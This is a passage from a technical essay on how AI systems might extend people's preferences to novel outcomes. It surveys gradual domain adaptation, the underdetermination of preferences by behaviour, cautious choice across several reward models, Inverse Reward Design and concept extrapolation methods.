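The method works here because the classes move less in a year than their distance from the boundary, called the margin. If they moved three units in one year, the lower class would land on the wrong side of the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for linear classifiers, on the assumption that the proportions of the two classes stay the same. Let $\gamma$ be the margin the classifier aims for and $\rho$ the furthest any example moves in one step. Let $L$ be a loss between 0 and 1 that counts errors and near misses. If $\rho < \gamma$, then with high probability

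$$L_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1 - \rho/\gamma}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + \text{sampling error},$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could achieve on the new batch. No such guarantee is possible for one large shift. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier with no loss on the source has the maximum loss on the target two small steps later, and training on the target alone doesn't help.

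But errors accumulate, because a wrong label in one batch becomes training data for the next classifier. If each shift is half the margin, the multiplier is 4. Over five steps, the full bound multiplies the initial loss by $4^6 = 4{,}096$, so a loss of one in ten thousand could grow to 0.41 even with unlimited data. This is a worst case, but the growth is not just an artefact of the proof, since the loss roughly doubles every two steps in another constructed example.

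The experiments were more encouraging. In one, the program learned from upright handwritten digits and then had to recognise digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. In the other, it learned to classify American high school portraits by gender from photographs taken in 1905–1935, and then had to classify portraits from 1969–1973.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source classifier, unchanged | 31.9% | 75.3% |
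| Self-labelling on the target only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-labelling on all unlabelled images at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-labelling batch by batch, in order | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The last two methods drew on the same intermediate images, so most of the gain on the digits came from taking them in order.

Another experiment used a different kind of gradual change. The intermediate batches contained only nearly upright digits and digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and the share of rotated ones rose by a twentieth each time. Accuracy was 33.5 per cent, no better than going straight to the target. Although the batches changed slowly, each rotated digit was as far from anything familiar as before. The same distinction applies when people introduce a technology. Giving a radical new drug to only one person in a hundred limits the damage, but it doesn't make the drug any more like the old ones.

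Later work produced less alarming bounds. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved that the error on the target after $T$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error on the source, $\Delta$ the average distance between neighbouring batches and $n$ the number of examples in each. The symbols $O$ and $\tilde{O}$ hide constants and slowly growing factors. Errors now add up instead of multiplying. The term $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path, so a detour costs accuracy. The older bound is still better in one case. If the first classifier is perfect, the classes remain separable and data are unlimited, it guarantees no error at all, whereas $T\Delta$ remains in the newer one.

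Wang and colleagues found that, with the source and target fixed, adding steps first lowered the error and then raised it. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replace the separate steps with a continuous path. In their comparison, this method reached 97.0 per cent accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6 per cent on the portraits, while the batch-by-batch method reached 83.8 and 82.6 per cent.

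All these guarantees need both the examples and their correct labels to change slowly. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. For preferences, it would mean that a small change in an outcome never makes a large difference to how good it is. The assumption would fail if a small change in a teddy bear's design made it able to suffer.

### Old labels and new judgements

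In these methods, every label comes from people's judgements about the source or from the program's own guesses, whereas in gradual generalisation people can supply new judgements at each step. *Algorithms and Theory for Supervised Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) is a closer analogue, because it studies a setting where correct labels arrive with each intermediate batch. Those labels can show that the program's boundary is in the wrong place, which the program's own labels can't.

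The program wouldn't need intermediate steps if it had enough labels from the target. People take small steps partly because they can't get the equivalent of those labels. Nobody can report on life with a technology that doesn't exist, and trying a distant outcome just to find out what people think of it may be dangerous.

People don't always judge each new case afresh. Suppose the café raises the caffeine in its strongest drink by 10 per cent at a time, and Mara accepts each new drink because it is so similar to the last one she accepted. If the drink starts at 200 milligrams, it will contain more than 2,000 after 25 steps. Like the algorithm, she is labelling each new case with her old judgement. Small steps help her only if she is willing to reject a drink. If she pays attention to how she feels after each one, she will stop long before 2,000 milligrams.

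A rotated 7 is still a 7, however the program classifies it, so the researchers could check the final answers. But for some novel outcomes, there may be no fact about what people prefer until they have lived with those outcomes, and then nobody can say whether a series of steps has led to the right answer.

### When small steps go wrong

Generalising preferences gradually gives people evidence they could not get from the old data and lets them correct mistakes while that is still easy, but neither advantage guarantees a good result.

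The preferences people end up with can depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose people give each new case the same verdict as the most similar case already decided, and cases lie on a line where closer means more similar, with an accepted case at 0 and a rejected one at 10. If a technology at 4 arrives first, people accept it because it is closer to 0 than to 10. They then accept one at 6 because it is closer to 4 than to 10. If the technology at 6 arrives first, people reject it because it is closer to 10 than to 0, and they then reject the one at 4 because it is closer to 6 than to 0.

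Judging each case on its merits would weaken this effect, but some institutions make early decisions hard to undo. Justice Hugo Black dissented in the chicken farm case for this reason. He thought that by basing the landowners' claim on the Constitution, the Court had limited the adjustments Congress could make as air travel grew.

More troublingly, the technology may change the values people use to judge it. People who grew up with a technology approve of it partly because they grew up with it. Australian support for IVF could even have risen without anyone changing their mind. If half of the adults in 2001 had joined the adult population since 1981, and the other half still supported IVF at 77 per cent, support of 95 per cent among the newcomers would produce the overall figure of 86. Later approval may still be better informed than earlier doubt. But approval would also be high if a technology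 made its users uncritical, and polls taken before and after can't distinguish what people learned from how their values changed.

Judging each step also takes time. The bombers began flying over the farm in May 1942, and the Supreme Court ruled in May 1946, without settling how much the family should receive. Four years is not long for a legal system, but if a technology took one such step every year, people would be living with four steps on which no court had ruled. An AI system that could develop many technologies at once would increase the number of unjudged steps, unless it waited for people to judge them.

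Some steps can't be tried on a small scale. One technology Hopster considers is reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, and a trial large enough to show what the altered climate is like would alter it for everyone. Other steps are easy to try but impossible to undo. If a company makes a thousand of Armstrong's teddy bears to find out what people think of them, and people decide that nobody should have made them, the bears will still need looking after. Mara, by contrast, can go back to her usual coffee if 240 milligrams makes her feel ill.

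## Assumptions that narrow the possible extrapolations

To judge a technology that is too dangerous to try or impossible to undo, people need assumptions that connect it with judgements they have already made. Monotonicity and continuity leave most rankings possible, but assumptions about how human values are organised can rule out more.

### Values that serve other values

De Font-Reaulx could guess that Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because he could assume that the cousin wants to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values in general have this structure, and that a utility function leaves it out. A utility function can record that someone prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, but not that she wants the vaccine only to avoid flu. He therefore divides the value of an outcome $o$ into two parts:

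$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

Here $r(o)$ is the *intrinsic value* of $o$, the value it has for its own sake. The sum is its *instrumental value*, which comes from making other outcomes $x_i$ more or less likely. Writing $\neg$ for "not" and $P$ for the person's own probabilities,

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\bigr] - \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\bigr].$$

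His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The impact of vaccination is then $-4 - (-10) = 6$. If she were already immune, vaccination would not change her risk, and its impact would be 0.

The probabilities have to reflect what vaccination causes. Suppose most vaccinated people are nurses, who meet many sick patients, so 12 per cent of vaccinated people catch flu but only 10 per cent of other people do. Those figures would give vaccination an impact of −2 even if it halved each nurse's risk. De Font-Reaulx avoids this error by using the probabilities that would hold if somebody intervened to bring the outcome about. The sum should also include only direct effects. If Miriam dislikes flu partly because she would miss work, the −100 already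 covers the missed work.

Knowing why someone values an outcome matters when circumstances change. An observer who sees Miriam get a flu shot every year could model vaccination as having an intrinsic value of 6 and no impact, or an impact of 6 and no intrinsic value. If a new strain evades the vaccine, so that her risk is 10 per cent with or without the shot, the shot is still worth 6 in the first model but nothing in the second. De Font-Reaulx warns that inverse reinforcement learning could easily produce the first model, because it looks for rewards in the things people choose.

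The formula also covers outcomes that have never happened. Suppose that if every satellite failed at once, a person's chance of losing their job would rise from 5 to 25 per cent, and that losing it is worth −1,000 to them. The impact of the failure on them is $-250 - (-50) = -200$. Nobody has chosen between keeping all the satellites and losing them, but people have settled judgements about jobs. De Font-Reaulx therefore expects a system that models these connections to infer quite easily that people don't want unprecedented catastrophes.

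The formula doesn't determine the intrinsic value $r(o)$ of a novel outcome, since that value doesn't follow from the outcome's effects. This hardly matters for the satellites, because their failure would be welcome only if $r(o)$ were above 200, and few people would value a sky full of dead satellites that much for its own sake. But people disagree about whether the existence of creatures like Armstrong's teddy bears is good or bad in itself, so in that case $r(o)$ matters a great deal.

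Adding up the impacts is a further assumption. If Mara judges a life by the lower of satisfaction and enjoyment, extra enjoyment adds nothing to a life that its owner thinks worthless, so no fixed value for enjoyment reproduces her judgement. An observer could treat each combination of satisfaction and enjoyment as a separate outcome, but then $r(o)$ is again unconstrained for every combination that nobody has lived.

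The formula also depends on beliefs that may be false or missing. De Font-Reaulx mentions a person who smokes only because he wrongly thinks that smoking hardly affects his health. Smoking scores well if the formula uses his own probabilities, but badly if it uses accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which probabilities an AI system should use. If a person has never heard of a technology, he may have no probabilities about it, and the system would have to supply them.

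### Grue emeralds and simple rules

When several rules fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. In Mara's case, it seems to favour "the more caffeine the better" over any rule that changes at 200 milligrams. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why judgements of simplicity are less objective than they look.

A thing is *grue* if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds that people first examine after the date.

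"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" to people who grew up with "green" and "blue", because they have to mention a date to define it. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if someone examines it before the date, and bleen otherwise".

The same thing can happen with Mara's drinks. Suppose a language has no word for caffeine but measures each drink by its *zing*, $z$, where a drink with $c$ milligrams of caffeine has

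$$z = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } c \le 200 \\ 200 - c & \text{if } c > 200. \end{cases}$$

The rule "the more zing the better" fits all her café choices and gives the drink with 2,000 milligrams a score of −1,800, far below orange juice. For speakers of this language, the caffeine rule is the one with an awkward exception:

$$u_1 = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ 200 - z & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

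Computer scientists measure the simplicity of a rule by its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. They can then give each rule a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K}$. While Mara orders from the menu, both rules fit perfectly, so her choices never change the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(\text{caffeine rule} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{zing rule} \mid \text{data})} = 2^{\,K(\text{zing rule}) - K(\text{caffeine rule})}.$$

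If the caffeine rule is ten bits shorter, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1, but they could be 1,000 to 1 against it in a programming language with zing built in. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this amount can be arbitrarily large.

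Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", because people have long used "green" to make predictions and nobody has used "grue". Entrenchment is a good reason not to expect blue emeralds. It helps less with a heart transplant patient, because "the heart has stopped" and "the person will never respond again" are both old ways of recognising death. The entrenched word can also be the worse guide. Mara's real preferences probably follow zing more closely than caffeine, because very high doses of caffeine can harm the heart.

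Simplicity rules out many extrapolations that look contrived in any language people use. But it doesn't distinguish between short rules, such as the mean and the minimum of satisfaction and enjoyment.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result concerns the gap between an act and the desire behind it, as in the earlier example of Ben's can of anchovies. They assume the observer knows the person's policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation. No real observer knows nearly this much. A *planner* $p$, which contains all the person's skills and biases, turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. An explanation of the person is a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

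All the following explanations fit everything Mara would ever do:

| What Mara wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A pleasant morning | Fairly well, though habit and advertising sometimes mislead her |
| Nothing at all | She acts as she does whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the action she wants most at that moment |
| To do anything except what she does | She always takes the action she wants least at that moment |
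| An unpleasant morning | She acts as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants, with the same lapses as in the top row |

Watching Mara at more cafés can't help, because the observer already knows what she would do there. Nor does it help to prefer short explanations, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. Take the shortest program that describes any pair fitting her behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the three middle rows. For example, "give an action 1 if it matches the policy and 0 otherwise" is the reward function of someone who wants to do exactly what she does. So for some small constant $c$,

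$$K(\text{middle row}) \le K(\text{shortest pair}) + c.$$

Adding two minus signs to the top row gives the bottom row. If $-p$ is the planner defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits whenever $(p, R)$ does and is about as short.

Getting the sign of $R$ wrong can lead to high regret. Let $V_R(b)$ be the value under $R$ of a system's behaviour $b$. The system's regret is $\max V_R - V_R(b)$ if $R$ is correct and $V_R(b) - \min V_R$ if $-R$ is. These add up to $\max V_R - \min V_R$, so at least one is half that range or more. Suppose that under $R$, coffee, tea and juice are worth 3, 2 and 1 to Mara. A waiter who can't tell $R$ from $-R$ minimises his worst-case regret by bringing tea. His regret is then 1 either way, which is half the range, whereas coffee or juice could give a regret of 2.

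So far, the argument shows that the silly explanations are nearly as short as any. Concluding that Occam's razor favors them also requires the sensible explanation to be a good deal longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture and support with informal arguments. A sensible explanation has to identify each of a person's biases and its exact size. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A policy specifies the payments, but not that this effect is a mistake while paying more for better chocolate is sensible.

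Reviewers for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the work, had doubts about an earlier draft. One complained that the draft set no upper limit on its constant $c$. If $c$ is large, a huge number of explanations count as nearly the shortest, so being one of them means little. The same reviewer first thought the draft assumed that the sensible explanation was complex, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing. The published version still leaves the size of $c$ to intuition, though a few lines of code seems a fair guess for most programming languages.

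Another objection is that the argument would prove too much. Physicists also explain events with a pair, the laws of nature and the initial conditions. One could instead combine empty initial conditions with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. If the real laws are the shortest way to generate that list, the fake law has to contain them plus some extra lines, so the real laws are slightly shorter. The sensible explanation of Mara, however long it is, could likewise be shorter than the silly ones, because they might have to contain it. The argument therefore has to show that the sensible explanation is more complex than the shortest alternative, not just that it is complex.

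This objection identifies a real gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that Occam's razor is enough. A brain may not divide into a part that wants and a part that plans as neatly as physics divides into laws and initial conditions. The shortest description of Mara's behaviour might be in terms of her neurons, with no reference to wants or plans. Even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, it may be only two minus signs shorter than the one that reverses both her preferences and her planning. For simple planners the two may be equally long, since "she picks what she likes best" is no shorter than "she picks what she likes least".

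Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the silly explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the middle rows, but a combination that uses one silly explanation in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

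The obvious fix is to assume that people's actions usually further what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, a belief about reward functions or reasonable behaviour that can't be learned from observation alone. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's motives and mistakes. They hope the rest can be inferred from a small set of these assumptions and enough data.

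Evidence about how a person decides could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls, which ends the betting and gives the money to whoever has the better hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call is consistent with both aims, even though they are opposites. Anyone who could read Alice's decision procedure could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But they would need to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and those parts aren't labelled in a brain.

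In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat something as a rational agent in order to predict it. Armstrong thinks the purpose of attributing preferences is instead to find out what would satisfy the person, so predictive success can't settle the matter. All five explanations of Mara predict her behavior perfectly, but only one would help someone bring her the right breakfast.

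### Preferences about preferences

Some normative assumptions could come from a person's views about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous or wishing they weren't afraid of flying. In a later research programme, Armstrong proposes using these views to build a complete utility function for the person.

He starts with *partial preferences*, which compare two situations that differ in one respect. For instance, someone doesn't want to walk down an alley because she might get mugged. The system collects such preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. It groups similar ones and extends each group to all situations, so a fear of muggers might become a general aversion to violence and theft. It then weights each extended preference and adds up the results. Her views about her own preferences raise or lower the weights.

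Some of these views bear directly on novel outcomes. A wish to be consistent is a reason to treat a new case like the old ones. Analogies can help when it is unclear whether a word applies. Someone who likes "natural" food may not know whether meat grown in a laboratory counts, but if she associates "natural" with healthy, traditional and unpolluting food, she can judge the meat on each of those points. Armstrong also builds in some conservatism by giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations and slightly penalizing outcomes that remain ambiguous. The designer's caution can therefore override preferences the person may feel completely certain about, such as what to do if plants turned out to be conscious.

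Suppose Mara's answers give satisfaction a weight of 0.7 and enjoyment 0.3. The life $P$, with a satisfaction of 10 and no enjoyment, then scores 7, and $R$, with 6 of each, scores 6. Mara also believes that she cares too little about enjoyment. This implies that enjoyment should get more weight, but not how much more, and the ranking depends on the amount. If the system raises the weight of enjoyment by a fifth and rescales the weights to add up to 1, $P$ still comes first with 6.6. If it doubles the weight before rescaling, $P$ drops to 5.4 and $R$ comes first.

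The general objection is that views about preferences are as underdetermined as the preferences themselves. The rule "be consistent" doesn't determine which of the three judgements about $A$, $A^+$ and $B$ to give up, and "follow the closest analogy" doesn't determine whether the teddy bears are more like pets or servants. A person's views about her preferences can conflict, as when she wants a simple moral system but wants to preserve every detail of what she now values. Appealing to her views about those views only raises the same problem again. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which people assessed their own values differently when the questions came in a different order.

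Armstrong's programme stops the regress by arranging the views in levels, each applying only to those below it, and combining them with a default method that he chooses. He accepts that this constructs the result rather than discovering it, and that many details are arbitrary. He hopes they won't matter much, because almost any way of combining a person's preferences will include a strong one against killing everybody. That is plausible for outcomes the person already condemns, but it doesn't help to choose between $P$ and $R$, or between two strange futures that each have some merit.

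One reader raised a more basic difficulty. They valued positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any, and they doubted that standard machine learning could extend this preference to such systems. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. He also thinks that if a machine told someone what they really preferred, they would almost certainly disagree, partly because a machine had said it.

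### Human-like concepts

Extending a judgement to a new case requires deciding which old cases the new one resembles. In a Gaussian process, the kernel represents this resemblance by setting how strongly the scores of any two outcomes are correlated. If a system's kernel matches people's sense of which outcomes are similar, the system might therefore extend their judgements roughly as they would.

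Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how similar the actions were to each other and scored each one from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. The researchers also collected similarity ratings from 16 models that turn text into numbers and from four versions of GPT. They used each model's ratings as the kernel of a simple learning program. The program learned people's scores for 25 of the actions by trying them and receiving feedback, then had to choose well among the other 25 without feedback.

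Programs with more human-like kernels generally chose better. The correlation between a kernel's human-likeness and the average score of the chosen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.53 for compassion, 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for enjoyability. The exception was difficulty, where human-like kernels brought no improvement on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities.

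For morality, the correlation rose to 0.77 when they measured human-likeness only by the similarities between familiar and new actions. It was 0.50 when they used only the similarities among familiar actions. Their mathematical analysis had predicted this difference, which fits the idea that extrapolation depends mainly on which familiar cases a new case resembles.

A correlation across models could arise because better models happen to be more human-like. To check this, Wynn and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of the human similarity ratings into each model's ratings, and performance improved for every model. A control experiment showed that human-like kernels aren't best for every task. When the program had to learn how many letters and other characters each description contained, a kernel based on length averaged a score of 80 during learning, compared with 70 for the human kernel.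 For morality, the human kernel scored 80 and the length kernel 44.

It is harder to tell how much of a human-like sense of similarity language models acquire from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict large amounts of general text. When Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models choose the actions directly, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run. This left little room for improvement, so human-likeness had a correlation of only 0.1 with the average score. The researchers attribute the high scores to the models' extensive training to follow human preferences. That training comes after pretraining, so the test can't separate the effects of the two stages.

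Results discussed earlier give some further evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models agreed more often about new answers when they shared a pretraining seed, so pretraining influences how a model extrapolates. But the pretraining runs differed mainly in their seeds, so learning from the same kind of text isn't enough to make models extrapolate the same way. The models in the *Deep Value Benchmark* had a usable concept of each value but tended not to rely on it when a more superficial feature fitted equally well.

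The new actions in Wynn and colleagues' study were new only to the program. All 50 came from the same collection of everyday situations, and the people who rated them were English speakers in the United States. When an outcome is new to people too, as with the teddy bears, they may not agree on what it resembles, so two systems could both have human-like concepts and still extend people's judgements differently.

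## Acting when several extrapolations remain

If two systems can both have human-like concepts and still extend people's judgements differently, a developer who builds only one of them risks relying on the wrong extrapolation. A system can instead keep a set of fitted models, such as the four rules for Mara's judgements of lives, and evaluate possible actions with all of them. It then needs a way to choose an action when the models give different results.

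### Choosing by the worst score

A cautious system finds the lowest score that any model in the set gives each option, then picks the option whose lowest score is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_i u_i(a).$$

Suppose the set contains two utility functions, which score one option (9,4) and another (5,7). The worst scores are 4 and 5, so a rule that picks the option with the higher worst score picks the second. Doubling every number in the second utility function changes none of its rankings of outcomes or gambles, but the options now score (9,8) and (5,14). The worst scores are then 8 and 5, so the same rule picks the first option.

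Other ways of combining the two functions have the same problem. In this table, an option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option under the same function:

| Rule | Original scores | Second function doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst score | Second option, 5 against 4 | First option, 8 against 5 |
| Highest average score | First option, 6.5 against 6 | Second option, 9.5 against 8.5 |
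| Smallest worst regret | First option, 3 against 4 | Second option, 4 against 6 |

The zero point matters too, at least when options are compared by their worst scores. Adding 3 to every score in the second function makes the worst scores 7 and 5, which also reverses the choice. Someone therefore has to settle the scale before acting on two utility functions, which isn't necessary with only one.

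One remedy is to scale the models so that they match on familiar cases. For instance, every model of Mara could give her orange juice a 0 and her coffee a 1. If the models agree about all gambles among familiar outcomes, their numbers will then match for every familiar outcome, whichever two set the scale. If they agree only about the order of those outcomes, the choice of scale affects how the models compare. Suppose one model puts tea at 0.6 and another at 0.2. Setting the scale by juice and tea instead of juice and coffee triples the second model's numbers relative to the first's.

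The four rules for judging lives already share a scale, since they all score Mara's familiar lives from 1 to 5. The worst scores are 0 for $P$, 0 for $Q$ and 6 for $R$, so the cautious choice is $R$. But this choice depends on which rules are in the set. Adding a rule that follows the mean up to 5 and then subtracts ten points for each point the mean rises above 5 would lower $R$'s worst score to −5, far below the score of the best familiar life. If the set contains every function that fits Mara's scores, each novel outcome gets arbitrarily low scores from some of those functions, so a cautious system will never leave the familiar range.

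A set that is too small has the opposite fault. Suppose it contains only weighted averages that give satisfaction between 70 and 90 per cent of the weight. They all score $P$ at 7 or more, so $P$ beats $R$. If Mara really judges lives by the lower of the two features, $P$ is worth 0 to her, and no amount of caution about the models in the set would reveal this. Ensembles of reward models failed in this way when all their members came to favour lists.

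### Reading a stated reward in its context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed a Bayesian version of cautious choice. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours quick routes and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her function literally may drive straight through it.

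Their proposal is to treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and only about the environment she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote and $w^*$ the weights she really wants. The features $\phi$ of a route count things such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes the robot would take under $\tilde w$ in the environment $\tilde M$ that she had in mind. Then

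$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\bigr).$$

Alice is therefore more likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour in $\tilde M$ that she would really approve of. A larger $\beta$ means that she is better at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*),$$

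where $Z(w^*)$ adds up the numerator over every function Alice could have written. Without it, weights that raise the reward of all routes equally would look more probable for no good reason.

No route in $\tilde M$ crosses lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever function Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the numerator nor $Z$. Her function doesn't penalize lava, but the robot can't tell from this whether she minds it.

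Computing $Z$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every function she could have written. One shortcut is to pretend that Alice demonstrated the behaviour $\beta$ times and apply inverse reinforcement learning to those imaginary demonstrations.

The robot still has to account for its uncertainty when it chooses a route. Suppose each step costs 1, a short route takes four steps including one across lava, and a detour takes eight. The robot has drawn three possible lava weights from its distribution: −10, 0 and 10. The short route then scores −14, −4 or 6, with an average of −4, and the detour always scores −8. A robot that maximises the average score crosses the lava, because averaging over the possible weights gives the same result as using the average weight, 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the highest worst score, which here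 is the detour.

They tried two versions of this rule, one that finds the worst set of weights for the route as a whole and one that finds the worst weights separately at each step. The second is more cautious and proved much more robust. It can use a different sampled set of weights for each type of terrain, so each type needs only one set that is pessimistic about it, whereas the first version needs a single set that is pessimistic about all of them.

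The scaling problem also affects the worst-score rule. If a designer measures features so that one option's features are all zero, that option scores 0 under every set of weights. The rule then picks it over any rival that scores below 0 under even one set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and found that measuring features relative to their average in the training environment worked best. They suspect this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the best choice may differ elsewhere.

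In the main experiment, the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and about 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the easiest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable weight for it. In a harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. In both versions, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward function literally. Every method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

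All these tests used a simulated Alice, so they don't show how well the model of her mistakes fits real engineers. The method also needs the candidate functions to include one close to what Alice wants. If the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would come close. A robot that avoids whatever she failed to mention will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as carefully as it avoids lava.

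Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to improving on this. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later development, adds such questions. It combines a designer's answers about several environments to update the distribution over weights, and then penalises states whose reward varies widely across the weights that remain. A penalty on variance treats possible gold and possible lava alike, so the method has to rely on the designer's answers to distinguish them.

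### Training models to disagree

To ask a good question, a system has to identify which interpretations of its data are worth asking about. Armstrong's *concept extrapolation* means extending a concept or goal to cases where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. The system produces several candidate extensions, and a person may then choose between them.

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong illustrates the first step with images that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features that could determine the label, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero predicts the label just as well, and so do hundreds of other fragments. If the system is then given unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can use them to identify the top and bottom digits as the features that can differ from each other. It would identify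 different features from images that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) turned this idea into a training method. The method gives one network several outputs, called heads. Training teaches every head to label the known data correctly and pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled new data towards statistical independence. If all the known cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, one head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A person can then choose between them by labelling one picture of a cow in the desert.

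Training the heads only to disagree would not work as well, because one head could reverse another's answer on every new picture while relying on the same feature.

The main test used photographs of birds. In the training data, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background. Their method, which used two heads and labels for the 16 pictures where the heads disagreed most, reached 82.4 per cent. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Using labels to choose between the two ordinary networks raised this only to 36.0 per cent, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background, and a person's labels help little when none of the models has learned the right feature.

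Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to an agent playing CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left and has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then placed the coin in random positions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
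| Simple program that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| New method, maximising the average of two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| New method, after a person chose one candidate | 71.7% |

The new method explored 50 of the changed levels without reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly. The agent then trained in the changed levels with the chosen function as its reward.

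The standard agent had no such practice, so some of the improvement may be due to practice rather than the better goal. Still, the new agent turned back for a coin it had passed, whereas the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The result is harder for others to check because the algorithm belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. The new agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the challenge as solved.

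Both methods need new data in which the features don't occur together. Developers can collect pictures of waterbirds on land, but they can't collect examples of outcomes that have never happened. A system would have to generate a description of such an outcome, and a person would have to judge the outcome from that description.

### Guarantees for agents that ask

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) begins with a problem that no agent can solve alone. Of two untried actions, one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that tries one to find out may be stuck with low reward.

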